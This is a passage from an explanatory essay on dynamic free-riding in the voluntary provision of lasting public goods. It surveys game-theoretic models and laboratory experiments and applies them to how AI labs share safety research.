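| Best Markov equilibrium | 90 | 5.9 | 4,000 |
| Straight-line Markov equilibrium | 75 | never quite | 3,906 |

The best Markov equilibrium ends with a larger stock than the open-loop one but leaves the contributors worse off, because they build so slowly. When the stock is empty, each gives about 12.65 units a year, barely more than the 12.5 under the straight-line rule. Contributions fall as the stock grows and start to rise only when it reaches about 83, so for most of the build-up each contributor still expects the others to slow down. Progress is even slower near the end, and the stock passes 85 only after about fifteen years, while the planner would get there in two and a half.

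More patient contributors mind the delay less. At a discount rate of 1%, each contributor gets about 47,000 from the best Markov equilibrium and 46,860 from the open-loop one. The better equilibria can therefore beat the static benchmark on welfare as well as on the size of the stock, but in this example only if contributors care a lot about the distant future.

### When nobody can take the stock back out

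Battaglini and colleagues found a similar range of outcomes in a different model, along with a condition that narrows the range. Each of n people receives the same income every year and divides it between private consumption and a durable public good. A pound of consumption is worth one unit of utility, and a stock G of the public good yields u(G), with each extra unit worth less than the one before. People multiply next year's payoffs by a discount factor β, which is close to 1 if they are patient. Unlike in Fershtman and Nitzan's game, the cost per unit contributed does not depend on how much a person contributes in a year.

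They first let people withdraw as well as contribute, as villagers can cut wood from a common forest. Any stock between two limits can then be the steady state of some equilibrium. The conditions are:

- lowest equilibrium: u′(G) = 1 − β(1 − δ)/n
- one person alone: u′(G) = 1 − β(1 − δ)
- highest equilibrium: u′(G) = 1 − β(1 − δ/n)
- planner: u′(G) = [1 − β(1 − δ)]/n

In the lowest equilibrium, the stock returns to the same level next year whatever anyone adds today. If I add a unit, the group cuts its contributions next year by whatever remains of that unit, and I get back only 1/n of that amount as extra consumption. In the highest equilibrium, a unit I add stays for good because all n of us contribute to replacing what wears out.

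To see how wide the range is, suppose that u′(G) = 10/G, with three contributors and a depreciation rate of 20%.

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| One person alone | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| Highest equilibrium | 62.5 | 131.6 |
| Planner | 107.1 | 144.2 |

Three people may build far less safety knowledge than one would alone, or nearly twice as much. Greater patience raises the highest steady state towards the planner's level but hardly affects the lowest. Adding people widens the range of steady states in both directions, so the model does not predict whether a larger group will have a worse free-rider problem.

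Battaglini and colleagues use a distinction like Figuières's between complements and substitutes. They show that a group's stock can end up above the level one person would maintain alone only if contributions are complements near the steady state, so that a larger stock leads people to contribute more. Equilibria that end below that level always involve substitutes near the steady state. Fershtman and Nitzan's effect is thus common in this model too, and does not depend on linear strategies or quadratic payoffs, but it is not the only possible outcome.

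The range of steady states shrinks when contributions are irreversible, so that nobody can withdraw them. Battaglini and colleagues give the example of a painting donated to a public museum, which the donor typically cannot take back. A later section discusses how far safety knowledge is like this. As depreciation approaches zero, all the steady states converge on the highest one that was possible with withdrawals.

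Preventing withdrawals can raise contributions even if nobody would have withdrawn anything. In the equilibria that Battaglini and colleagues describe, the stock rises to its steady state and stops, with no withdrawals along the way. But in a poor equilibrium, I hold back because I expect the others to take some of the stock out if it grows further. If they cannot, the stock above a certain level falls only as fast as it wears out, and whatever I add there is safe from withdrawal. That makes me willing to contribute more when the stock is just below that level. People at slightly lower stocks foresee this and contribute more too, and so on down to the steady state. The planner's choice is the same with or without withdrawals, since a planner never adds to the stock in order to withdraw from it later.

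Making contributions irreversible removes the bad equilibria but not ordinary free-riding. In the example with β = 0.9 and almost no depreciation, the steady states run from about 14 to 100 when withdrawals are allowed, and only the one near 100 remains when they are not. One person alone would also maintain a stock near 100, whereas the planner would choose 300.

Closing the rest of the gap requires patience. The published article, *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), states that for any level of depreciation the highest steady state converges to the efficient level as people become more patient. This also holds with withdrawals, but the inefficient steady states remain. The slower the good wears out, the more patient people have to be. As in Fershtman and Nitzan's game, people share only the cost of upkeep, not the cost of waiting, even in the best equilibrium. If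 upkeep is tiny, waiting accounts for most of the total cost, so a small amount of impatience leaves a large gap.

Even if the steady state is efficient, the path to it may not be. A planner in this model puts all available income into the public good until the stock reaches its target, which takes a finite number of years. In the equilibria that Battaglini and colleagues study most closely, the stock approaches any steady state above the lowest one but never reaches it. In some of their other equilibria, the stock can overshoot and undershoot the steady state in ever smaller swings, and under further conditions it can cycle forever.

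### Seeing the stock as a reason to contribute

The previous section suggested that watching the stock makes people hold back, but Dockner and Nishimura reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that each unit contributed costs one unit, which is more than it is worth to the contributor, although it may well be worth the cost to the group. If contributors know only their own contributions, the only equilibrium is that nobody gives anything, since giving nothing is best whatever the others do.

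If the contributors can see the total, positive contributions become possible. When all n contributors are alike, Dockner and Nishimura's rule simplifies to

φ(G) = [(r + δ)G − f(G) + D]/(n − 1),

where D is a constant that sets the general level of giving. Because another unit is worth less to each contributor than r + δ, its yearly cost in interest and depreciation, the rule rises with the stock. When someone adds a unit, the others raise their contributions by exactly the difference, so the previous section's steady-state condition holds at every level of the stock. Under some conditions, including enough patience, one value of D makes the planner's stock a steady state. In their example, where the group's total benefit is G^α, the number of contributors must also be small. If α is 0.5 and a fifth of the stock wears out each year, the result holds for fewer than six contributors at an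 interest rate of 5%, and for fewer than four at 10%.

One reason to doubt that people would behave like this is that the rule leaves every contributor indifferent. An added unit always returns exactly what it costs, so contributing nothing gives the same payoff as following the rule. The rule is an equilibrium because nobody gains by deviating, but a contributor with the slightest preference for spending the money elsewhere would stop. Some of Battaglini and colleagues' equilibria have the same weakness, because their contributors must be indifferent over the range where the rule slopes upwards. In Fershtman and Nitzan's game, by contrast, the cost of another unit rises with effort, so each contributor has a single best amount.

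The other reason is that the efficient steady state is unstable. Dockner and Nishimura's equation for next year's stock implies that a small gap between the stock and the efficient level grows by a factor of 1 + r each year, so a stock slightly below that level keeps falling and one slightly above it keeps growing. The rule would keep the stock at the efficient level if nothing disturbed it, but would not bring it there from any other level. The result therefore shows that contributors who observe the stock do not necessarily free-ride, but it gives little reason to expect an efficient outcome.

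The reversal that Marsiliani and Renström describe depends on the unusual spending habits mentioned in the previous section. If people consume less as they become richer, someone who saves more induces the others to give more to the public good, which gives everyone a reason to save. This doesn't require people to coordinate on a good equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium should one expect?

Game theory can identify the self-consistent outcomes, but when there are many it does not determine which one people will choose. Jaakkola and Wagener argue that if the players understand the game and can talk before it starts, we should not expect the equilibrium without jumps, since everybody can do at least as well in another. They see climate negotiations as a way to agree on a good equilibrium. No court or treaty body would need to enforce the agreement, because following the rule is in each country's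 interest once it expects the others to follow it. Work on other problems gives some support to the idea that good outcomes are possible. *Solving Nash equilibria in nonlinear differential games* (2026) reports that countries or firms polluting a shared lake can reach an equilibrium close to full cooperation, even though the lake's condition depends on two quantities instead of one.

Talking can also undermine the agreement. The trigger-like rules work because a deviation leads everyone to a worse steady state. Once the players start moving toward that state, they would all gain by agreeing on a new target, and a group that can coordinate on the best rule can probably do this too. If they expect to renegotiate, the threat deters nobody. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that all their equilibria have this problem from some starting points, and they leave it to future research.

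The better rules are also more demanding. The straight-line rule only requires contributors to give a little less when the stock is a little higher. A trigger-like rule requires them to agree on an exact target and on what to do on each side of it, and if an accident pushes the stock past the target, the drift begins even though nobody deviated. Jaakkola and Wagener report a result by Schumacher, Reddy and Engwerda that a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff from every starting stock, but only if it contains more and more jumps. Companies or governments seem unlikely to settle on such a rule without a written agreement.

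How accurately contributors can observe total effort also matters. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) studies a game in which they can infer it only imperfectly from the growth of the stock. This game has only one equilibrium in which everyone always behaves alike, and effort in that equilibrium depends only on the stock. If contributors could infer total effort exactly, there would be several such equilibria, some with higher payoffs. Even with imperfect inference, the game has better equilibria in which people take on different roles, but these need even more coordination.

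When the stock starts near zero and contributors can measure it only roughly, the pessimistic equilibrium seems the safer prediction, unless they have arranged something better in advance. This is not a theorem, and the laboratory evidence does not entirely support it. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016), participants built up the public good too slowly but ended with more of it than the Markov equilibria predicted.

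## What if safety research pays off only when complete, builds on earlier work, or may fail?

In the games so far, each unit of knowledge is useful at once and takes the same effort to produce whatever people already know, and research always produces something. Under these assumptions φ′, the slope of each contributor's rule, is usually negative when each extra unit of knowledge adds less benefit than the last. Any of these assumptions may fail for safety research, and the slope can then change sign.

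### A project that pays only when finished

If a public good is useful at any size, a contribution by one party leads the others to contribute less, as Fershtman and Nitzan found. Kessing (2007), in *Strategic Complementarity in the Dynamic Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, showed that making the good useful only once complete, like a bridge, is enough to reverse this effect, so that each contribution leads the others to contribute more.

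Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, solve a game of this kind with the method used earlier for Fershtman and Nitzan's. G now measures progress towards a finish line Q, and nothing wears out. Each of n contributors pays x²/2 a year for its effort and receives a reward R when G reaches Q. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation loses its yearly benefit and becomes

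rV = [(2n − 1)/2](V′)², with V(Q) = R.

A quadratic solves it, and the resulting rule is again a straight line:

φ(G) = [r/(2n − 1)] × [G − Q + √(2(2n − 1)R/r)].

The slope, r/(2n − 1), is positive. Labs do the work now but get the reward only when the research is complete, so each unit of work is worth more to them when completion is near.

In an example with the author's own numbers, two labs work on a project that needs 15 units, each lab receives a reward of 15 on completion, and the discount rate is 10%. Each lab contributes φ(G) = 0.5 + G/30 units a year, where G is the total contributed so far, so its rate rises from 0.5 at the start to 1 at completion. If one lab puts in an extra unit at the start, the other lab's yearly contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.533, the first lab's later contributions also rise, and the project finishes after 9.4 years instead of 10.4. The extra unit's effect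 on the total grows over time, whereas in Fershtman and Nitzan's game the others' reactions wore it away.

| | Starting effort of each, per year | Years to finish | Discounted payoff of each | Largest project that gets finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab alone | 0.23 | 20.1 | 0.27 | 17.3 |
| Two labs, open-loop | 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.81 | 20 |
| Two labs, Markov | 0.5 | 10.4 | 3.75 | 30 |
| Planner with two labs | 0.98 | 5.7 | 4.82 | 34.6 |

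The Markov labs do better than the open-loop labs, which reverses the usual ranking. A lab has an extra reason to work early if it knows its partner will respond to progress, rather than taking its partner's plan as fixed. Being able to observe the stock roughly halves the payoff loss relative to the planner.

Georgiadis (2014), in *Projects and Team Dynamics*, proves that when a project pays off only on completion and progress is random, each team member still works less than a planner would want at every stage. The paper also shows that this result depends on impatience. If people do not discount the future, they have no reason to hurry, and effort falls to zero.

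### Projects that nobody finishes

A more serious problem is not obvious from the last column of the table. The two labs will not do a project of 32 units, even though it is worth doing for them together. *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* (2018) finds this pattern in a similar game, where groups that do not cooperate give up worthwhile large projects and finish the others too late.

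Projects between 17.3 and 30 units also have a second equilibrium, in which neither lab ever starts. Neither would take on such a project alone, and each expects the other to do nothing. Georgiadis and Powell point out this possibility. The positive slope therefore helps only labs that already expect one another to take part.

Admati and Perry described the abandonment problem in *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991). In their model, two partners take turns contributing to a project, and neither can get its money back. The game has a single equilibrium path, on which the partners may leave a worthwhile project unfinished.

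For example, suppose that each unit of work costs 1, that finishing is worth 10 to each lab, and that a payoff one turn later is worth 0.9 as much. If only one unit of work remains, the lab whose turn it is will do it, because leaving it to the other lab would delay the reward of 10 by one turn and reduce its value by 1. One turn earlier, a lab will put in at most 1.71 units to bring the project to that point. The turn before that, the limit is 1.39, then 1.12, and so on. Together with the final unit, these limits add up to 10, so a project that needs 11 units never starts, although it would be worth 20 to the two labs together.

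Each lab's past spending cannot be recovered, so it gives the other lab no reason to contribute. Admati and Perry compared this with a game that has an efficient outcome, in which partners make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost.

This case is bleaker than the one in the table because every unit of effort costs the same, so two labs gain nothing by splitting the work. In the table, doing a lot in one year is expensive, so two labs gain by splitting the work and can finish a project that neither would do alone.

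### Small steps

Marx and Matthews reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000). In their model, anyone can contribute any amount in any period, and everyone sees the total but not who gave what. If the horizon is long, the participants have similar preferences, and they are patient or can act often, some equilibria essentially complete the project. In some of these, the time to completion shrinks towards zero as the periods get shorter.

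The mechanism is Thomas Schelling's old idea that people who would never hand over a large sum on trust may hand over a small one and see whether the others do the same. Suppose two labs share a ten-unit project. Each unit costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each lab, and completing the project gives each lab a bonus of 0.3. If the labs have one chance to contribute 5 units each, a lab gains 1.7 by contributing nothing, because it saves 5 in costs and loses 3.3 in benefits.

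Suppose instead that each lab contributes half a unit per round, and both stop for good if the total ever falls short. Skipping a round saves a lab 0.5 but loses it 0.3 in that round, a net gain of 0.2. The lab also forfeits the final bonus and whatever the remaining rounds would have brought. The bonus alone is enough to keep both labs contributing through all ten rounds. If the steps were a tenth as large, a bonus a tenth as large would be enough.

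The rule "carry on while the total is on schedule" is not a Markov strategy, since it depends on the last round as well as on the stock. Its effect is like that of a very large positive φ′, because if one lab withholds a unit, the other withholds all its later units. Like the trigger-like rules in the pollution game, it relies on the labs carrying out a threat that both would prefer to abandon once one of them has withheld a unit.

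### More contributors, and partial rewards

Team size affects effort differently here than in Fershtman and Nitzan's game. Georgiadis finds that members of a larger team work harder than members of a smaller one when the project is far from completion, and less hard when it is close. Adding a member makes free-riding more tempting, because others will do more of any work I skip. But it also brings completion closer, which makes everyone's work more valuable today. When the project is far from completion, members do little work anyway, so they save little effort by shirking and the second effect is stronger.

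In the example with two labs, adding a third would make each of them work harder as long as more than about 17 units remained. With less remaining, each would work less than it does in a pair, although the three would always do more in total. If each lab gets the full reward however many others take part, everyone gains from every new member. If the labs share a fixed prize, the best team size is limited and grows with the length of the project.

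Kessing's result is for equally patient contributors. *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* finds that when contributors differ in patience, whether they do more in response to one another's work depends on how large the difference is.

The assumption that the project yields no benefit until it is complete also matters. When Georgiadis lets a project yield a growing yearly benefit before completion, effort can rise at first and then fall, because near the end the team already enjoys most of what finishing would bring. In that case, the slope φ′ is positive early on and negative later. If the project can also be cancelled after too many setbacks, effort may instead be highest near cancellation and near completion, and lowest in between.

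Suppose a method for aligning very capable models is worth nothing until it works. Visible progress would then encourage rivals to contribute, so a lab would gain by publishing early results. The danger would be an agenda so long that no lab expects the others to finish it. If the unfinished method also made today's products behave better, labs would start to reduce their effort once it did most of what they wanted, before anyone had solved the whole problem.

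### When discoveries make later discoveries cheaper

So far the same effort has always added the same amount to the stock. Economists who study growth often use a more general formula for the production of knowledge:

dG/dt = (x₁ + … + xₙ)^λ × G^θ.

The exponent λ determines how much more new knowledge people produce when more of them work at the same time. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.75, doubling total effort yields only 1.68 times as much new knowledge.

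The exponent θ describes how existing knowledge affects the productivity of new research. If θ is zero, existing knowledge has no effect. If θ is negative, discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, because people make the easy ones first. If θ is positive, past work makes new research more productive. With θ = 0.5, a field with four times as much knowledge produces twice as much new knowledge in a year from the same effort.

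A change of variable shows what this does to free-riding. (The derivation is the author's own.) Let λ = 1, let θ be below 1, and let a share δ of the stock wear out each year as before. Define

H = G^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ).

H measures the stock by the effort that went into it instead of by what it contains. Dividing the growth equation by G^θ gives

dH/dt = x₁ + … + xₙ − (1 − θ)δH.

This is the equation of the original game, with slower depreciation if θ is positive. Everything from that game carries over once the benefit is also expressed in terms of H. One more unit of H adds G^θ units of knowledge, and each of these is worth f′(G) a year, so the yearly value of one more unit of effort is

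f′(G) × G^θ.

The first factor falls as knowledge accumulates, because the remaining benefits shrink. The second rises if θ is positive, because the same effort produces more knowledge. Contributors reduce their effort as the stock grows only if the first effect is stronger.

Suppose that f′(G) = a/G^η, so that η measures how quickly further knowledge loses its value. The value of effort is then a × G^(θ − η), which leaves three cases:

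- If θ is smaller than η, effort loses value as the stock grows. Contributors cut back, φ′ is negative, and dynamic crowding-out occurs, though it is milder than if θ were zero.
- If θ equals η, effort always has the same value. This is the case b = 0 from Fershtman and Nitzan's game. With a marginal cost of cx, each contributor gives a/[c(r + (1 − θ)δ)] a year whatever the stock, and only ordinary free-riding remains.
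- If θ is larger than η, effort gains value. A contributor who adds to the stock makes the others' next contributions more worthwhile, and φ′ is positive.

When θ is negative, cumulative research worsens free-riding. Each easy discovery leaves harder ones for everyone else, which gives them a second reason to slow down.

Duplication changes how much labs contribute but not the comparison between θ and η. When λ is below 1, a lab's work is worth less if others are working at the same time. This gives labs a reason to hold back today, but that reason depends on others' current work, not on the size of the stock.

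How far a positive θ helps therefore depends on how quickly benefits fall. In Gan's formula, each unit of knowledge multiplies the hazard by e^(−1). If the stakes and the level of capability stay constant, f′(G) is proportional to e^(−G), and the value of effort, e^(−G) × G^θ, rises only until G = θ. With θ = 0.5, research has removed 39% of the original hazard by that point. Beyond it, contributors start to hold back again, even though each discovery still makes the next one easier. In this formula, cumulative research therefore protects against dynamic free-riding only while the field is young.

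Shared software may be the simplest example of research that builds on earlier work. Once a common framework such as Inspect exists, writing another evaluation takes less work, and each new published component makes later evaluations easier still. A lab that contributes early gets more contributions from its rivals later, as long as there are still evaluations they all want. A lab that waits saves effort only if someone else has contributed first, so these savings give the labs no reason to all wait at once.

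### When nobody knows whether an approach works

The stock itself can also change unpredictably. In *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty*, Kwon (2019) studies two players who share a stock that erodes at a random rate and can add to it at a constant cost per unit. A single decision maker would top up the stock immediately whenever it fell below some level. Two identical players have an equilibrium in which both contribute gradually, because each would rather the other did it. If the players differ, this equilibrium no longer exists and at least one of them tops up immediately, which reduces the loss from free-riding.

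A research approach may also be a dead end, and the only way to find out is to try it. The standard model is the two-armed bandit, in which a player divides time between two options, a safe arm with a known payoff and a risky arm that may be better or worthless. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the model to many players who see one another's results. Information then becomes a public good, so each player would rather have someone else run the experiments.

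*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) made the model easier to solve. The safe arm pays s a year. The risky arm is either good or bad. A good one produces successes at random, m times a year on average, and is worth g a year, which is more than s. A bad one never produces anything, so the first success proves that the arm is good. Until then, each failure makes everyone a little more pessimistic. Players base their choices on p, their shared estimate of the probability that the arm is good.

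A lone player gives up when the cost of another short trial equals what the trial might reveal. While trying, the player loses s − pg a year. With probability pm per year the trial succeeds, and from then on the player earns g instead of s for ever, a gain worth (g − s)/r. Setting pm(g − s)/r equal to s − pg gives the cut-off belief

p(one player) = rs / [rg + m(g − s)].

A group of N players that wanted the largest total payoff would count the gain N times, since everyone learns from one success:

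p(group) = rs / [rg + Nm(g − s)].

With s = 1, g = 2, r = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a lab working full time on a good approach succeeds once every five years on average. A lab working alone gives up when its belief that the approach is good falls to 25%, while a cooperating group of three continues until that belief falls to 12.5%. Starting from even odds, belief reaches the first cut-off after 5.5 lab-years without a success and the second after 9.7. If the approach is good, the lone lab wrongly abandons it one time in three, and the group one time in seven.

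Three labs that each pursue their own interest experiment less than is best for the group. Keller and colleagues show this for every equilibrium where players act on the shared belief alone. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all players follow the same rule, they stop at the same cut-off as a single player. In an earlier version of the work, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) note that the total amount of experimentation does not depend on the number of players. Ten labs would give up on the approach after 5.5 lab-years in total, the same as one lab.

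They also take much longer over it. In the symmetric equilibrium with these numbers, the three labs work on the approach full time until the belief falls to about 46%. When it has fallen to 40%, each lab spends 23% of its effort on the approach, and at 30% only 1.5%. The belief takes about sixteen years to reach 30%, compared with little more than four for a lab working alone. Each lab would rather not run the next experiment itself, because one of the other two may run it first.

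In terms of the slope, a failed experiment is a contribution that makes others contribute less, because it gives everyone a reason to stop. Cooperating labs would also cut back, since they should give up on an approach that keeps failing. The waste arises because self-interested labs slow down long before the evidence justifies it.

### Taking turns

Keller and colleagues show that there is no equilibrium in which every lab works full time until its belief falls to an agreed cut-off and then stops. Just above the cut-off, if all the other labs are working, a lab does better by not working, because it will get their results anyway.

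Some equilibria have certain players experimenting while others wait. Those in which players switch roles a finite number of times all produce about the same amount of learning, and players do better the more evenly they share the work. If players switch infinitely often, they can acquire an approximately efficient amount of information, but they acquire it too slowly. All these equilibria give a higher total payoff than the symmetric equilibrium at any belief where players in the symmetric one would split their time between experimenting and waiting.

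So three labs that took turns working on an agenda would learn faster than three labs that each kept a small team on it. But they would need to agree on who goes first, and each would prefer to go last.

### Being encouraged by others' future work

Bolton and Harris found an opposing effect, which they called the encouragement effect. If I experiment now and the result is promising, the others will experiment more, and I will learn from their work too. This gives me a reason to work today, so that I get that information sooner. Georgiadis borrowed the name for the similar effect in joint projects.

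The effect does not arise in the three-lab game above, and Keller and Rady explain why in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010). For it to arise, a pioneer who continues past the point where a lone player would stop must make the others more likely to return to the risky arm, and what they then do must be valuable to the pioneer. In the exponential game, a success brings the others back but also settles whether the risky arm is good, so the pioneer has nothing left to learn from them.

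In the 2010 model, a bad arm can also produce successes, but less often. One success is therefore encouraging but not conclusive, and the pioneer can still learn from the others' follow-up work. All equilibria in which strategies depend only on the shared belief now have an encouragement effect. They remain inefficient because each player still ignores what the others gain from its experiments.

The size of the effect therefore depends on how much a single success settles. Suppose nobody knows whether interpretability tools can reliably reveal that a model is deceiving its users. If one convincing demonstration would settle the matter, each lab can wait for a rival to produce it, and adding labs will not increase the number of attempts. If a first result would be suggestive and need checking on other models, a lab that publishes it can expect rivals to do some of the checking, which makes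 the result worth more to that lab.

Public failures are useful too, because rivals can avoid repeating them. But they also reduce rivals' effort, which a lab that cares about the answer may regret if it wanted them to keep trying.

Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) study a race in which investors try in turn to achieve an innovation and learn the outcome of each attempt only after a delay. Without the delay, investment stays constant until the shared belief reaches a threshold, then stops for good. With the delay, investors alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks, because waiting for pending results can be worthwhile even if a competitor might innovate first. If safety experiments take months to produce results, a lull in work on an agenda would not by itself mean that labs had given up on it.

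## What do experiments and other shared research efforts show?

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey tested their theory on 129 students at the California Institute of Technology and Columbia University. Their laboratory study, *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, shows what people do when they know exactly how large the stock is and what it is worth. Nobody knows this about real research, so economists studying funders outside the laboratory can only look at how one budget changes when another does.

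### A lasting public good in the laboratory

Participants played in groups of three or five. In every period, each member of a group of three received 20 units of play money, and each member of a group of five received 16. They could keep the money or put it into a common project. A member who kept k units earned

k + 4√G

in that period, where G was the size of the project. Nothing in the project wore out, so a unit that someone contributed once went on paying everyone.

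After each period the experimenters rolled an eight-sided die and ended the game if it showed a one or a two. The 75% chance of continuing has the same effect on incentives as a discount factor of β = 0.75. Participants saw how much each member of their group had contributed. They played ten games, changing groups each time, and earned roughly $20 to $50.

In five of the ten sessions, members could also take money out of the project, up to an equal share each. Contributions were final in the other five.

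A contributor who took the others' plans as fixed would value an extra unit at 2/√G per period, or 8/√G over the expected life of the game, and would stop contributing at G = 64. This static benchmark is the same whether or not members can withdraw contributions. In the Markov equilibrium with withdrawals, the project stops at 7.1 units with three members and 5.5 with five, because the group takes out whatever anyone adds beyond that. When contributions are final, the project grows slowly towards 64 in the Markov equilibrium. A planner would build 576 units for a group of three and 1,600 for a group of five.

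Strategies that punish past behaviour lead to the opposite prediction about withdrawals. Three people who can take money out could sustain a project of about 520 by threatening to run it down if anyone defects. The threat is weaker if nobody can take money out, so a larger project in the sessions with withdrawals would have been evidence that people cooperate in this way.

| | Markov prediction after ten periods | Observed median, periods 9–11 | Static benchmark, long run | Planner after ten periods |
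|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, withdrawals allowed | 7.1 | 16 | 64 | 576 |
| Five members, withdrawals allowed | 5.5 | 26 | 64 | 800 |
| Three members, contributions final | 43.6 | 306 | 64 | 576 |
| Five members, contributions final | 42.2 | 350 | 64 | 800 |

Groups that could withdraw money ended up with about 2% of the planner's long-run stock, well below the static benchmark. (In ordinary public-good experiments, where the good lasts one round, contributions usually fall to 10–20% of the optimum after ten rounds.) Groups that could not withdraw money built four or five times the static benchmark, but only about half of what a planner would have built in the same time. All four types of group built too little and too slowly, but more than the Markov equilibrium predicts.

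The long-run figures for withdrawals come from few observations, because the die ended most games early. Only three of the 110 groups of three in those sessions reached the tenth period. The evidence for a gap between the two versions is much stronger, because the gap was already significant in the first period.

That first period also gives the best evidence that people anticipate what others will do later. The project started empty, so nobody could take anything out yet, and participants in both versions faced the same choices. Yet those who knew that withdrawals would be possible later contributed about 25% less than the others in groups of three and 16% less in groups of five.

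### Early generosity and later decline

Participants contributed far more at the start than the Markov equilibrium predicts. The predicted first contribution ranged from about 1 to 7 units per person, depending on the version, while the median actual contributions ranged from 10 to 15.

Where people could withdraw money, projects grew at first but soon shrank. In groups of three, the median project grew to about 40 units by the second period and fell to 11 by the fifth. In groups of five, it fell from 67 units in the second period to about 23 in the fourth. Across those sessions, 28% of decisions in groups of three and 36% in groups of five were withdrawals.

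When contributions were final, early generosity could not be undone, but that explains only part of the large stocks. The median group of three had 92 units by the second period. Once the stock passed 64, a self-interested contributor who expected no reward for cooperating should have given nothing, yet the group went on to build it to more than 300. At 306 units, another unit costs the giver 1 and returns only about 0.46 to them, although it is worth 1.37 to the whole group. Contributions did fall, from a median of 15 units per person to 4.5 in the tenth period.

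People didn't free-ride more with practice. When they could withdraw contributions, the stocks in the last five games were about the same as in the first five. When contributions were final, the later games produced larger stocks.

The theory also predicts slightly smaller projects in groups of five than in groups of three. In the experiment, the groups of five built larger ones, though the difference was significant in only about half of the periods. The groups of five also had 80 units to spend in each period, while the groups of three had 60, so the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from that of budget.

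### Did participants respond only to the stock?

To find out, Battaglini and colleagues ran a version of the withdrawal game that lasted one period. Participants received the usual payoff, plus an immediate payment equal to what the final stock would have been worth to them if everyone had gone on playing the Markov equilibrium:

k + 4√G + 0.75 × v(G),

where v(G) is that future value. Anyone who cares only about the current stock should behave the same way in both versions. But nobody can reward or punish the others in a one-period game, so any extra contributions in the full game would suggest that people were doing so.

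A new set of 54 participants played 40 rounds each, in new groups every time. The project's starting stock was one of eight sizes between 0 and 35, each used five times. Because the experimenters set the starting stock, this part of the study gives an unusually clean measure of φ′, the slope of a contributor's rule. A straight line through the average contributions (the author's own fit) has a slope of −0.40 for groups of three and −0.27 for groups of five, compared with −0.33 and −0.20 in the Markov equilibrium. People contributed less when the stock was larger, and the decline was slightly steeper than the theory predicts.

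This confirms that people react to the stock when doing so raises their payoff. It doesn't show that they can foresee how others will react, because the experimenters built those reactions into the payoff.

When the project was empty, members of groups of three gave an average of 6.5 units in the one-period game and 9.5 in the full game, compared with a prediction of 2.4. More than half of the excess in the full game therefore appeared even with no later periods to consider, and this part probably reflects generosity or error. At stocks between 5 and 20, results were similar in the two games.

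The largest difference came at a stock of 35. Members of groups of three took out 7.5 units on average in the one-period game but added 4.2 in the full game. Few groups of three reached that stock in the full game, though, and those that did were the more cooperative ones, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a typical group would do with a large stock.

Battaglini and colleagues also tested whether participants in the full game responded to what the others had done in the previous period, controlling for the size of the stock. They did in every version, and the response was around four times stronger when contributions were final. The stock itself had a small effect in the same regressions, about −0.01 per unit when contributions were final, −0.04 for groups of five with withdrawals, and indistinguishable from zero for groups of three with withdrawals. These slopes are much flatter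 than in the one-period game, partly because a large stock in the full game is a sign of a cooperative group.

Conditional cooperators, who gave more when others had given more, made up 79% of participants in the sessions where contributions were final, but only 27% in the sessions that allowed withdrawals. Battaglini and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this difference. One possibility is that when people can take money out, a drop in the project's size looks like theft and quickly ends cooperation, but the experiment did not test this.

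### Experiments on shared resources

People also mix Markov behaviour and cooperation when they draw on a common pool instead of building one. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) gave participants a game in which strategies that depend on past behaviour could have produced the efficient outcome. Most found it difficult to cooperate. Even when participants had a lot to gain from cooperating, the most common behaviour fitted a Markov strategy, although such strategies became less popular as the gains increased.

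The number of options may also affect cooperation. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* describes Vespa's finding that cooperation may be possible when people have two actions to choose from, but not three. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that their own participants, who could contribute any whole number of units, found reward-and-punishment strategies too complicated to coordinate.

Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, examined whether people understand that their choices affect the future. They compared games in which current choices determine the next situation with games in which chance does, and found that participants readily took the difference into account. This matters for dynamic free-riding, which can't occur among people who ignore the future effects of their choices.

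In another set of experiments, Vespa and Wilson varied how strongly participants affected one another. When each person's choice strongly affected both the others' current payoffs and the situation they would face next, most groups reached the efficient outcome by responding to past behaviour. When the experimenters removed either effect, more people responded only to the current situation, as in a Markov equilibrium. Adding more possible situations also made this more common, but adding small random disturbances did not.

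Laboratory experiments also show multiple equilibria. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people harvested a continuously renewing resource, and different pairs settled at different long-run resource levels. Simple rules of thumb led to levels similar to those of the best equilibrium. How aggressively people harvested depended on the initial size of the resource, so starting with a larger one could help. Earlier theory suggests that the starting level also matters for public goods, because some good equilibria can preserve a large stock but cannot build one from nothing.

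### How governments respond to one another's research spending

Outside the laboratory, the closest match to shared safety knowledge is medical research on diseases that mostly affect poor countries. Anyone can use the results, there is little commercial demand for them, and a few governments and foundations pay for most of the work. *Strategic interaction among governments in the provision of a global public good* (Kyle, Ridley and Zhang, 2017) studies how other funders respond when the United States changes its spending on research into one of these diseases.

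The data cover 15 infectious and parasitic diseases from 2007 to 2014 and include 398 funders in 41 countries. The US government supplied 59% of the money. In a simple comparison, other governments spend slightly more on a disease when the US does. This is weak evidence that US spending causes the increase, because an outbreak or a scientific breakthrough can persuade everyone to spend more at once. In the Fuqua School of Business's *When the U.S. Spends More on Fighting a Disease*, Ridley says there are many such cases.

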